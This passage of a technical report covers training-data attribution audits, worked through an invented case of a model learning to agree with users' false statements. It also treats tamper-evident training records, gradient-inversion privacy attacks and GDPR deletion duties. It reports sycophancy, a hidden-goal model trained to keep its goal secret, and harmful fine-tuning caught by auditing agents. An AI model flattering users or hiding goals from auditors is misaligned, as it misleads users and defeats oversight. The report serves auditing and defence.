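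*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines a signed hash chain with random replay during training. Each entry in the chain contains fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after an update. To fingerprint the weights, the software projects each weight matrix onto a few fixed directions and hashes the result, which is fast enough to do at every update. The software also repeats randomly selected updates and compares them with the declared training procedure. A false change either alters the weight fingerprint or has to affect many weights, which makes a replay of that step more likely to reveal it.

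For a model with 2 billion weights, Liu and Sharma report that training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Their method adds far less overhead than OPEN-1B's approach, partly because it does not require identical results on every type of hardware. It also provides less certainty, since it replays only some of the updates. The fast version depends on a program that runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or extract its code. They also assume a trusted verifier who has the complete starting state. An auditor who doubts these assumptions would need stronger protection for that program.

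Cryptographic proofs of correct training could remove the need for replay, but they are still too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and the invented model is 800 times larger.

### False records that were false from the start

A deposited hash can show that a record hasn't changed since the deposit, but not that the record was true. Similarly, Liu points out that replaying logged interactions cannot establish that whoever made the log was honest. Replaying training is stronger in one respect, because undeclared data change the weights, so the replayed weights won't match the recorded ones. The table shows which kinds of false record each method would reveal for the invented model, assuming exact replay of every step in the stretch.

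| What happened | Exact replay | Deposited hashes | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer edits day 200's training log on day 300 | Reveals it if the edit changes the training | Reveal it | Copies of the log held elsewhere |
| Training used conversations that the log omits | Reveals it at the first affected step | Do not reveal it | Unusual weight changes |
| Employees wrote conversations that the log attributes to users | Does not reveal it | Do not reveal it | Account and server logs |
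| The log omits rejected conversations | Does not reveal it | Do not reveal it | Number of conversations that arrived |
| Undisclosed training took place before the first saved checkpoint | Does not reveal it | Do not reveal it | Records of the earlier training |
| Users received a different model from the recorded one | Does not reveal it | Do not reveal it | Replies that users saved |

Recording employee-written conversations as user conversations would be especially misleading in an attribution dispute. The two replays could correctly show that the 4,000 conversations raised the agreement score by 0.2, and the developer could then falsely blame its users for a habit that its own staff had taught the model.

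Evidence from outside the developer's logging system helps with cases like these. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips for large-scale training occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explains each copy. An undisclosed training run could then leave evidence even if the developer never logged it. Shavit acknowledges that the design has unsolved problems, and many existing chips lack the security features it needs. The saved weights would also not show who wrote a conversation.

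For the last case in the table, an auditor can collect prompts and replies that users saved at the time and calculate how probable the replies are under the recorded checkpoint and sampling settings. If many are extremely improbable, probably either a different model produced them or the log has the wrong prompts or settings. A single improbable reply is weak evidence, because the saved text may be incomplete or the user may have edited it.

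## Carrying out an attribution check after an incident

On the morning of day 231 of the invented training run, support staff pass on complaints that the model now agrees with false statements it used to correct. The users were talking to the day 230 checkpoint. An investigator has to find out whether training data caused the change and, if so, which data. The scores in this incident are also invented, and the compute estimates assume that 1,000 steps take the hardware a full day.

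### Securing the evidence before the repair

Quick repairs after an incident can make it harder to tell which weights and system prompt produced a reply. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a Friday in April 2025, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. A reply saved on Sunday and another saved on Monday could therefore come from the same weights with different prompts, or from different weights. The invented developer should log the time of every such change.

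After an incident, the developer should stop automatically deleting checkpoints and logs, as far as its privacy duties allow, and keep the exact training software and some machines of the type that ran it.

The investigator then checks whether the weights are responsible. They run the prompts from the complaints on the day 230 checkpoint and on one from day 150, with the same recorded system prompt, saved notes and sampling settings. If both versions accept the false statements, the cause is probably in the prompt or the notes. OpenAI saw cases where users' saved memories made the sycophancy worse.

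Next, the investigator writes 1,000 new prompts, each containing a user's mistake, and uses half of them for the search. The other half will be the 500 fixed prompts in the final claim, and nobody runs them until the last test. Otherwise the investigator could choose a day and a group of conversations that happen to suit those prompts.

### Finding the day, and when bisection misleads

In bisection, the investigator tests the middle checkpoint, keeps the half of the run in which the behaviour changed, and repeats. Finding one day out of 230 this way takes about eight tests. But the agreement score takes little compute to measure, so the investigator can score every daily checkpoint instead. With 500 prompts and two replies per prompt, 231 checkpoints (including the starting model) take 231,000 forward passes. A forward pass uses about a third as much compute as training on an example of the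 same length, so scoring all the checkpoints uses about as much compute as 150 training steps.

| End of day | Agreement score on the search prompts |
|---|---|
| 150 | −1.04 |
| 198 | −1.01 |
| 199 | −1.01 |
| 200 | −0.73 |
| 201 | −0.72 |
| 230 | −0.69 |

The score is negative when the model prefers to correct the mistake. Here it jumps by 0.28 on day 200 and hardly moves on other days, so bisection would have found the same day. Bisection works less well with other histories.

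If the score had risen on day 60, fallen on day 90 and risen again on day 200, bisection would have found only one of the two rises. If the score had risen by 0.0014 a day for 200 days, bisection would still have returned a single day, the one on which the total crossed the chosen threshold. In their study of forgetting, Ren and colleagues distinguish these patterns as collision, in which a few updates conflict strongly with what the model already does, and erosion, in which many weak conflicts add up and no single day accounts for the change.

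They also give a measure that helps to recognise a collision. For a token in the training text, its energy is

1 − 2p + Σ qⱼ²,

where p is the probability the model gave that token and the sum runs over the probabilities qⱼ of all possible tokens. If the model gave 0.95 to another token and 0.01 to the one in the text, the energy is about 1.88, close to the maximum of 2. If it gave 0.95 to the token in the text, the energy is close to 0. An unusual number of high-energy tokens on day 200 would point to a collision.

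Earlier training can also contribute to a change that appears only later. In an experiment in *MathaMAGICal*, one copy of a small model trained on code and another on web text, then both went through the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. Afterward, the copy trained first on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. A search over checkpoints would place both improvements in the arithmetic phase but would not show why one was larger.

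### What reading the data adds

The investigator can search the 512,000 occurrences in day 200 for conversations in which the model accepted a falsehood. Several tests of AI agents as auditors suggest how much such access helps.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed an auditing game in which one team trains a model with a known problem and other teams try to uncover it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published later that year, repeats a game that human research teams had played, with an AI agent as the auditor. The model had a hidden goal and had been trained to keep it secret. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second layer of software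 pooled the findings of many agents. Anthropic says the data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. The percentages may be too high, because the team also used this game to develop the agent.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, separate data access from other tools. Their agent gave a risk score to each of 13 fine-tuned models, eight of them harmful. The table shows how often a harmful model scored higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance.

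| What the agent could use | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 |
| The fine-tuning data | 0.849 |
| Both | 0.788 |

Reading the data helped far more than asking questions, and doing both was no better than reading the data alone. Even the best combination of tools in the study caught only 56.2% of the harmful audits at a 1% false alarm rate.

Without access to the training data, an auditor's results depend on how they question the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an agent various tools, none of which searched the training data. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. For models that deferred to users, the nearest match to the invented incident, the agent succeeded in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41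 when it could also read transcripts of longer test conversations. The investigator in the invented incident should therefore include some long conversations among the search prompts, in case the model gives way only after a user insists.

These studies measure whether an auditor can discover a problem. In the invented case, users have already reported the problem. Searching the records from day 200 can suggest which conversations caused it, but can't confirm that they did.

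### How long a stretch the scores can cover

The investigator replays day 200 with nothing removed, confirms that the final hash matches, and measures the score on the search prompts every 100 steps. The score rises throughout the day, most steeply between steps 199,401 and 199,500, where it gains 0.05. The investigator chooses this window for scoring.

*MathaMAGICal* gives good reason not to run MAGIC on all 31,000 steps from day 200 to day 230. The paper trained language models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic consisted of single operations and chains that multiply and then add. The test was 200 problems that add and then multiply, an order that never appeared in training. The training arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short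 programs.

MAGIC carries one quantity backwards through every training step, and for an 86-million-weight model that quantity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the full run of 30,518 steps, this growth would multiply it by at least 10⁵², while a 32-bit number can't exceed about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not usable numbers. Limiting the quantity's size at each step fixed the overflow, but the scores still did not predict the results of retraining, with an LDS of 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Twelve retrainings per seed were too few to distinguish these values, or even a moderate correlation, from chance. The invented stretch is slightly longer than this run.

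Over 100 steps, growth at the same rate multiplies the quantity by less than 1.7. The researchers started four windows from saved checkpoints of the 152-million-weight model. Each window used 512 blocks of text per step, matching the number of examples per step in the invented run. They repeated the training for each window 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time, and compared the results with the scores for eight test problems.

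| Stage of learning | Problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

In the smaller model, accuracy depended strongly on the window. The last step count below is calculated from the amount of data.

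| Blocks per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.854 |
| 64 | 200 | 0.08 |

With a fixed amount of data, smaller batches mean more steps, so the poor result for 64 blocks could come from either the batch size or the number of steps. *MathaMAGICal* does not name either as the main factor. The team never ran the smaller model with 512 blocks for 100 steps, which would have helped to separate the two. The three rows with 256 blocks suggest that window length matters, but the longer windows also contained more data, and most settings used a single seed.

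The evidence also comes from two much smaller models. The invented model has about 50 times as many weights as the larger one. The two models learned one kind of arithmetic in one format, and all four main windows came from a single training run. A 100-step window is a sensible starting point for the invented model, but the investigator has to confirm that the scores predict the results of retraining that model too.

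Changing the optimizer to suit MAGIC can also change what the model learns. The experiments added a constant of 10⁻⁶ to AdamW's average of squared gradients before taking the square root, because without it the smaller model's scores were not finite. With a constant of 10⁻⁴, the model no longer learned arithmetic. Even 10⁻⁶ makes the update about ten times smaller for a weight whose average is 10⁻⁸. The investigator can calculate scores with a modified optimizer, but should use the recorded optimizer for the retraining that tests them.

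As reported earlier, patterns across families of data carried over between runs, but rankings of single blocks did not. Worked examples and isolated facts were consistently over-represented among the top-scored 5% of blocks, and just as over-represented among the 5% with the most harmful scores. Their average scores were close to zero, so the top of a ranking alone does not show whether a family helps overall.

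To measure how much each family of data contributed to the skill, the team removed one family at a time from the point where the skill appeared and trained on the remaining data for eight passes, with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after removing random blocks. It solved 126 without isolated facts, 139 without programs, and about 144 without descriptions. Removing web text raised the result to 163 but also raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, which could explain the gain. Worked examples used the same format as the test, so part of their effect may come from the format.

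### Scoring and retraining one window

In this invented example, the window contains 51,200 occurrences. MAGIC scores them all for the average of the 500 search prompts, which takes as much compute as 300 to 500 training steps. The investigator then reruns the window from the same state with zero weight on the 400 highest-scoring occurrences. They do the same for each of 48 random groups of 400, matched for conversation length because long conversations may have larger effects whatever they contain.

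| Occurrences with zero weight | Fall in the agreement score at the end of the window |
|---|---|
| 400 with the highest scores | 0.041 |
| 48 random groups of 400 | Between −0.004 and 0.005 |

If the scores were useless, the top group would have only a 1 in 49 chance of beating all the random groups. The investigator can also compare the predicted and observed changes for all 48 random groups to see whether the scores predict small effects. This comparison needs a very exact replay, because ordinary rounding drift could hide such effects. In *MathaMAGICal*, removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by between 0.08% and about 1% of its value.

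*MathaMAGICal* also shows why this retraining is necessary. Its single-checkpoint method failed to predict the results of retraining, yet it ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which looks right for an arithmetic test.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compares the same kinds of removal (the most influential examples, the least influential or a random selection) in research on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one area makes a model behave badly in others. The remaining examples are not repeated to make up for the missing ones. In *Concept Influence* (2026), removing the highest-scoring examples from the training data of models with 7 and 8 billion weights reduced unwanted traits, including sycophancy, and training on those examples alone strengthened those traits. These models are about as large as the invented one, which makes the small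 scale of *MathaMAGICal* less worrying, though they were not continually trained.

Removing the documents with the highest attribution scores does not always change a model's behavior much. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Coalson and colleagues in which removing the top 10% of documents reduced a model's toxicity by no more than 10%. Common words and isolated odd tokens had inflated the scores of harmless documents. Reducing the influence of the toxic passages themselves worked much better.

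The investigator therefore reads the 400 conversations. In most of them, a user states something false, the reply accepts it, and the user gives a thumbs up. The selection log shows that they came through selection rule 8, which the developer tried only on that day. A search for all conversations that fit this description finds 4,000 on day 200, about 400 in each window.

This description is a guess based on one window, so the investigator tests it on another. Between steps 199,701 and 199,800, giving zero weight to the 400 conversations that fit the description lowers the score by 0.026, again more than doing the same to any random group. The investigator chose these conversations without using scores, so this result supports the description itself.

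Tracing the fault to a source can also lead to a better repair. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigated a harmful behaviour that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, had not planted. The behaviour came from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Filtering out the examples that the method identified reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%, and removing the contributions of the problematic source models reduced it by 85%. Each reduction may depend partly on how much data the change affected.

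Giving the conversations zero weight shows that they mattered, but not which part of them did. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) takes the same 1,600 of 64,000 examples and either deletes them, doubles their weight, or replaces their answers with ones that show the behaviour or its opposite. The investigator in the invented example could similarly keep the users' false statements and replace each reply with a correction. If that lowered the score much further than zero weight did, the same prompts could also teach the model to correct mistakes. Replacing the replies is a different counterfactual from giving the conversations zero weight, so it needs its own claim.

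### From the window to the current model

So far the investigator has shown that certain conversations raised the agreement score within two 100-step windows. But the complaints are about a model that trained for another 30 days. Later training may have erased or amplified the effect, or training on later conversations might have produced the same habit even without the earlier ones.

The investigator sets the weight of all 4,000 conversations to zero, replays day 200, and continues training to day 230. On the reserved prompts, the score at the end of day 200 is −0.72 in the real run and −0.98 without the conversations, an effect of 0.26. On day 230, the real score is −0.67. The table gives three possible scores for the counterfactual run on that day, all compatible with the same results inside the windows.

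| Score on day 230 without the conversations | Remaining effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 0.21 | Most of the effect lasted |
| −0.69 | 0.02 | The day 230 model would have agreed almost as much without them |
| −1.28 | 0.61 | Later training amplified the effect |

Only the replay can distinguish these. Adding up the window scores doesn't work, because removing the earlier windows changes the weights that the later windows' effects depend on.

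Suppose the replay gives a score of −0.88. The template's claim of a rise of at least 0.2 then holds narrowly. The score on day 199 was −1.00, so it would have risen by 0.12 even without the disputed conversations, and the investigator has not explained that rise. The replay also keeps the conversations from days 201 to 230 unchanged, although the altered model would have received different ones.

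The window tests, including the random groups, take about a week of cluster time. The counterfactual replay takes 31 days, and by then the live model has moved on by at least another month. If the replay runs s times as fast as live training and starts D days behind, it catches up after

D/(s − 1) days.

A replay that runs at the same speed as live training never catches up with it. At twice the speed, a replay that starts from the end of day 199 when live training has reached the end of day 239 catches up on day 279. The developer therefore has to decide on repairs using the window results and a replay of day 200, and can check the claim about the day 230 model only after the longer replay.

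### Writing up the result

Matlin and colleagues separate questions that attribution studies often treat as one, such as which data contributed to a result, what might explain it, and whether changing the data helps. The table applies these distinctions to the invented inquiry.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| High scores in one window | These conversations probably contributed during those 100 steps | That removing them changes the model |
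| Retraining without the top-scored group | Removing them lowers the score in that window | Why they had this effect |
| The shared link to selection rule 8 | A possible explanation | That the model learned from the feature the investigator noticed |
| The test in a second window | The description predicts an effect in data that did not suggest it | That the effect lasted |
| Replay to day 230 without the conversations | The claim about the day 230 checkpoint | That similar conversations would have the same effect in later training |

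The last row matters for the repair. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, and that data with little effect early on may become useful later. Excluding such conversations from future training may be wise, but the developer should test that separately.

The write-up should list every window, group and prompt set that the investigator tried, including those that showed nothing. Finding one striking group after testing two is much stronger evidence than finding one after testing fifty. The write-up should also state whether the replay matched bit for bit, and give the range of results from the random groups so that readers can judge the size of the effect.

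### Two inquiries at OpenAI

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update and the goblin habit show how far a developer can get without this kind of retraining.

| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Goblin habit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of the behaviour | No release test for sycophancy; user feedback and early usage afterwards | Counts of creature words in live answers and during training |
| Where the change appeared | One update | Several releases, mostly under one personality |
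| Evidence about the cause | List of changes, tests of each change, trial with a few users, testers' comments | Reward scores for answers to the same task, with and without the words |
| Removal and retraining | None reported | No controlled test reported |

The GPT-4o inquiry could compare the model before and after a distinct update, because OpenAI still had the earlier version and could also restore it. But the evaluation and user trial records from before the release were misleading, since general evaluations looked good and trial users liked the model. In hindsight, the best warning came from some expert testers, who had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

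OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately before combining them, but it lacked evidence about their combined effects. The changes it names include memory, fresher data and the use of feedback. Testing every combination of just these three would take eight versions of the model, including the old one. Without such tests, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

The goblin inquiry used more detailed records. OpenAI had the answers produced during reinforcement learning and their rewards, so it could trace the habit to the "Nerdy" reward. It also tracked how often creature words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the personality that earned the reward. OpenAI then searched the fine-tuning data and found other overused creatures, including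 raccoons and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This is stronger than the evidence in the GPT-4o inquiry, but OpenAI's fix made it harder to confirm. The company removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so if the habit disappears from a later model, nobody will know how much each change contributed. With saved checkpoints, OpenAI could rerun part of the original training on the recorded answers, once with the Nerdy reward and once without it, to measure how much of the rise in goblin mentions depends on the reward.

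## Handling personal data, deletion requests and retention periods

The investigator in the invented incident read conversations a month after users wrote them, and an auditor would need the same conversations to replay day 200. The conversations may contain names, diagnoses and complaints about employers. In the European Union, users can often have their conversations erased, and each erasure removes data that an exact replay needs.

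### What each record can reveal

| Record | What it can reveal | What an intruder needs besides the record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text and tokens | Everything the user wrote, including facts about other people | Nothing |
| Identifiers | When and how often someone used the model | A list linking identifiers to accounts |
| Plain hashes of text | Whether a guessed text is in the data | A good guess |
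| Checkpoints | Memorized passages; whether training used a known text | Suitable prompts, or the text itself |
| Optimizer state from two neighbouring steps | The summed gradient of one step | A subtraction, then an attack on the gradient |
| Full gradients | Much of the text, in favourable conditions | The weights at that step |
| Gradient sketches | Whether a guessed text is right; perhaps more | The weights, the projection seed and a guess |

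A plain hash protects short texts poorly. A message that is just a ten-digit phone number has only 10 billion possible values, so a computer that hashes a billion of them a second can find the number within ten seconds. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

The identifier manifest also needs protection. Abdullah X warns that keeping an identifier that encodes someone's identity may conflict with a deletion policy even after the text is deleted. A random identifier is safer, but it still reveals a person's pattern of use if all their conversations share it.

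Language models memorize more of the text they see often, and sometimes reproduce passages word for word, as Oualha (2025) explains in *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies. Deleting a conversation from the data store doesn't change any checkpoint already trained on it. Choi and colleagues use a memorization test to check a developer's list of training data, and the same test would help someone find out whether a particular person's text was used in training.

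The optimizer state can give away a gradient. Rearranging AdamW's first formula gives

g_t = (m_t − β₁ m_{t−1}) / (1 − β₁),

so two neighbouring states reveal the summed gradient of the step between them, apart from rounding. Checkpoints a day apart don't allow this subtraction. The temporary states that an auditor saves for MAGIC do, so the auditor should delete them when the calculation ends.

### Recovering text from gradients

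Gradient inversion attacks reconstruct training data from gradients. In a linear layer, each row of an example's gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's input vectors, one vector per token. If the example has fewer tokens than each input vector has dimensions, the rows span only part of the input space, and an attacker who has the weights can test which tokens would produce vectors in that part.

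For a hypothetical layer with 4,096 inputs, a conversation of 300 tokens covers at most 300 directions, and a microbatch of eight such conversations covers at most 2,400. A full step of 512 conversations has 153,600 tokens, enough to cover all 4,096 directions. Every word then fits, so the test can't distinguish words that were in the conversations from words that weren't. A microbatch's gradient is therefore much riskier to store than a whole step's.

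The embedding layer, which holds one vector per vocabulary token, can leak more directly. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) notes that this layer produces gradients only for words in the training data, which reveals the words but not their order. *AEGIS* (2026) identifies two further leaks, in the attention and feed-forward layers. The sketches in the invented training run cover those two layers but not the embedding layer.

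In most recent experiments, the attacker knows the weights and reads the gradients without interfering in training, much like someone who has stolen an archive. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Gemma 3 4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, using passages from Wikipedia. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) compares full gradients with those of adapters, which are sets of added weights like LoRA's. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the overlap between the recovered and original words or tokens, with 100 meaning complete overlap.

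| Study | Model and text | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, one passage of 16 tokens | 98.8 | 71.1 with noise of 0.001 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, eight passages of 16 tokens | 92.2 | 19.4 with noise of 0.001 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, four passages of 16 tokens | 99.1 | 94.5 with gradients in a 16-bit format |
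| Meerza and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, four short sentences | 96.6 | 55.7 or 41.1, depending on the adapter |
| Meerza and colleagues | GPT-2, clinical notes | 77.0 for 16 notes | 20.2 for 128 notes |

Storing gradients in 16 bits saves space but gave almost no protection. Noise and summing worked better, especially together. However, an earlier attack called DAGER recovered nothing even at the lowest noise level, so a developer who had tested only against DAGER would have thought the data was safe.

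Summing gradients can also fail against a better attack. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates candidate texts, computes the gradient of each, and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. When the gradients of 16 film reviews were summed in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it scored 76.4 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that takes order into account, compared with 31.6 for DAGER.

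Measured leakage depends on whether a study counts tokens or whole documents. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, studied training in which a user's device runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. Someone watching the traffic between them recovered 97.38% of tokens, but only 37.77% of 32-token documents without any error. A document with one wrong token can still disclose a diagnosis, so counting only error-free documents understates the harm.

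None of these experiments attacked random sketches like those described earlier. The closest comparison is adapter gradients, which are also small, but the results for them conflict. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) points out that DAGER works on LoRA only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank (typically 1 to 64) of the added matrices. MineGrad's own attack avoids this limit by tampering with the model before training, which a thief of old records can't do. But *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 99 for batches of up to 128 examples. That attack exploits an adapter placed directly after the embedding layer and does not directly apply to other designs.

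The same counting argument applies to a sketch of 32 by 32 numbers per layer. Any conversation longer than 32 tokens can fill all 32 directions, so DAGER's test should fail. This doesn't guarantee privacy, because a future attack might combine the layers. A hypothetical model with 224 such layers would store about 229,000 numbers per conversation, far more than are needed to encode 300 tokens.

Guessing is a more immediate danger. If a clinic's messages differ only in which of 1,000 diagnoses they name, a thief with the weights and the projection seed can compute a sketch for each diagnosis and see which matches the stored one. An auditor verifies a sketch in the same way, so the developer can't block guessing without also blocking verification. But it can store the seed apart from the sketches and treat both as personal data. Politis and Pappas similarly advise protecting what a split model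 sends as carefully as the text.

### What the GDPR asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Its storage-limitation rule, Article 5(1)(e), allows an organisation to keep such data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so the developer has to choose a period and justify it. "We check each month's training within 90 days" is a stronger justification than "An auditor may want this one day" because it gives a specific purpose and a time limit.

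Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand erasure on several grounds, for example when the developer no longer needs the data, or when they withdraw their consent and the developer has no other legal basis. The developer must erase the data without undue delay. Under Article 12, it has a month to tell the person what it has done, or up to three months if requests are complex or numerous. It may keep data that it needs to comply with EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. An attribution inquiry in a lawsuit might qualify for the legal claims exception, but routine auditing probably wouldn't.

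Whether these rules cover a checkpoint depends on what someone could extract from it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board adds that regulators can order a developer that used personal data unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model.

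In its February 2025 recommendations on AI, France's regulator, the CNIL, said that cost, impossibility or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns the model itself. This gives a developer some room to refuse requests about old checkpoints, but it does not justify keeping text that the developer could easily delete.

### One deletion request

Suppose conversation 71833706 in the invented training run is one of the 4,000 disputed conversations. Training used it once, in slot 3 of microbatch 17 at step 199,418. On day 245 its author asks for it to be erased, and no exception applies.

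| Copy | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Text, tokens and interaction log | Deletes them |
| Notes that the assistant saved from the conversation | Deletes them |
| Gradient sketch | Deletes it, because it could confirm a guess |
| Backups and caches | Deletes them or lets them expire, and repeats the deletion after restoring any backup |
| Copies held by auditors | Tells the auditors to delete them, as Article 19 generally requires |
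| Manifest entry | Replaces the identifier with a random marker |
| Checkpoints from after step 199,418 | Tests whether anyone could extract the text |

Filling the deleted conversation's slot with a zero-weight dummy keeps the rest of the step as recorded, so the auditor can still compute the run without that conversation. Abdullah X stresses that leaving the row out of the replay's data store doesn't show whether the data remains in backups, caches or checkpoints, so the developer has to search those separately.

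But nobody can recompute the original run past that slot. A replay of day 200 with nothing else removed matches the recorded hashes up to step 199,417 and then diverges, because one conversation's gradient is missing and can't be recovered from any other record. For the same reason, an auditor can no longer score the conversation with a different loss or test what would have happened if training had used it without the other 3,999.

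The only remaining trace of the conversation's influence is in the saved checkpoints. An auditor could compare the real day 230 checkpoint with a replay that omits the conversation, but could no longer confirm that their software reproduces step 199,418 exactly. Even a tiny error could be as large as the effect of a single conversation. If the developer also deletes the old checkpoints, this comparison is impossible too.

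The claim about the whole group is easier to check after the deletion. Its counterfactual gives all 4,000 conversations zero weight, so the replay doesn't need the deleted text. The auditor compares the replay's result with the saved day 230 checkpoint and checks the software on the stretches of training before and after the gap.

Deleting a conversation outside the disputed group makes the claim harder to check than deleting one inside it. The claim depends on keeping all other data as recorded, which is no longer possible. The auditor has to run two replays without the deleted conversation, one with the disputed group of 4,000 and one without it. That doubles the work to 62,000 steps, and the result applies to a model slightly different from the one users received.

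If users erase only 0.01% of the conversations from day 200, about 51 slots become empty. If these are scattered at random, the first is on average around step 20 of the day's 1,000, and an exact check of the original run has to stop there. The developer should therefore have each stretch of training audited while its data are complete, and keep the auditor's signed result after the text is deleted.

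Removing the conversation's influence from the live model is a separate task. Replaying training from the end of day 199 to day 245 would take 46 days at live training speed. A developer that logs the weight change from each batch could instead subtract the affected batch's change. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) says this method uses a lot of memory and struggles to remove the deleted example's effect on later gradients. The paper also reports that, with approximate methods, later deletions can disturb earlier ones, which is a serious drawback for a model subject to deletion requests every day.

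### Remedies and what they cost the auditor

| Remedy | What it protects | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed pseudonyms | Identities in the manifest and logs | The ability to group conversations by user without the key holder's help |
| One encryption key per person | Text and sketches, including backup copies | Everything under a key, once the developer destroys it |
| Short-lived text, longer-lived hashes | Old conversations | Replay after the text expires |
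| Inspection in a secured environment | Data against copying | Free choice of software and some independence |
| Noise in stored sketches | Single conversations, if there is enough noise | Precise scores for single conversations |

Abdullah X suggests using keyed pseudonyms in the manifest. The developer calculates each pseudonym from the user's identifier and a secret key, so a stolen manifest contains no names. Oualha cautions that pseudonyms give weaker protection than anonymisation, that the lookup tables must also be protected, and that many jurisdictions treat pseudonyms as personal data. A developer that can reverse the pseudonyms still has to meet its storage and erasure duties under the GDPR. An auditor who suspects that a few users supplied the harmful data needs to know which conversations came from the same user, so the developer could give each user a new random label every day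 and destroy any record that links a user's labels across days.

The developer encrypts each person's text and sketches with a separate key and destroys that key when the person asks for erasure. This makes even forgotten backups unreadable, provided no copy of the key and no decrypted cache survives. A regulator may still ask whether encrypted remains count as erased, because Article 17 does not mention this technique. Replaying a day of training in the invented example would require the keys of everyone whose conversations were used that day, so the key service has to stay available to auditors. The technique doesn't help with checkpoints, because the weights mix everyone's data.

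Hashes let an auditor check a text that someone else supplies. If a user kept a copy of a conversation from day 200, the auditor can confirm that the conversation was on that day's list even after the developer has deleted its own copy. The developer should mix a random number into each hash and store that number with the conversation. If the developer destroys both after a deletion request, nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash, but an auditor can still verify the day's overall fingerprint.

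In a secured environment, the auditor's program runs next to the data and only approved results come out. This limits copying but does not extend how long the developer may keep the text. The auditor also has to trust that the environment contains the real records, and previously deposited state hashes help confirm this. The approved results should cover groups of conversations, because a score for a single conversation may reveal something about its author.

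Noise affects single conversations more than groups. When an auditor adds up 4,000 sketches, a shared signal grows 4,000-fold while independent noise grows only about 63-fold. We don't know how much noise a sketch would need, but judging by the 71.1 score in the table, a small amount may give little protection. *AEGIS* instead masks the revealing parts of the gradient and reports almost no text recovery across 11 models. But training uses the same masked gradient, so a developer can't add this protection to an archive afterwards.

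### What the law requires developers to keep

The EU AI Act requires several kinds of record, but not the training records that a replay needs.

| Duty | What it covers | How long | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk systems (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Events recorded automatically during operation | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
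| Technical documentation of high-risk systems (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Design, training methods, origin and selection of data, tests | Ten years after the system goes on the market | The same dates |
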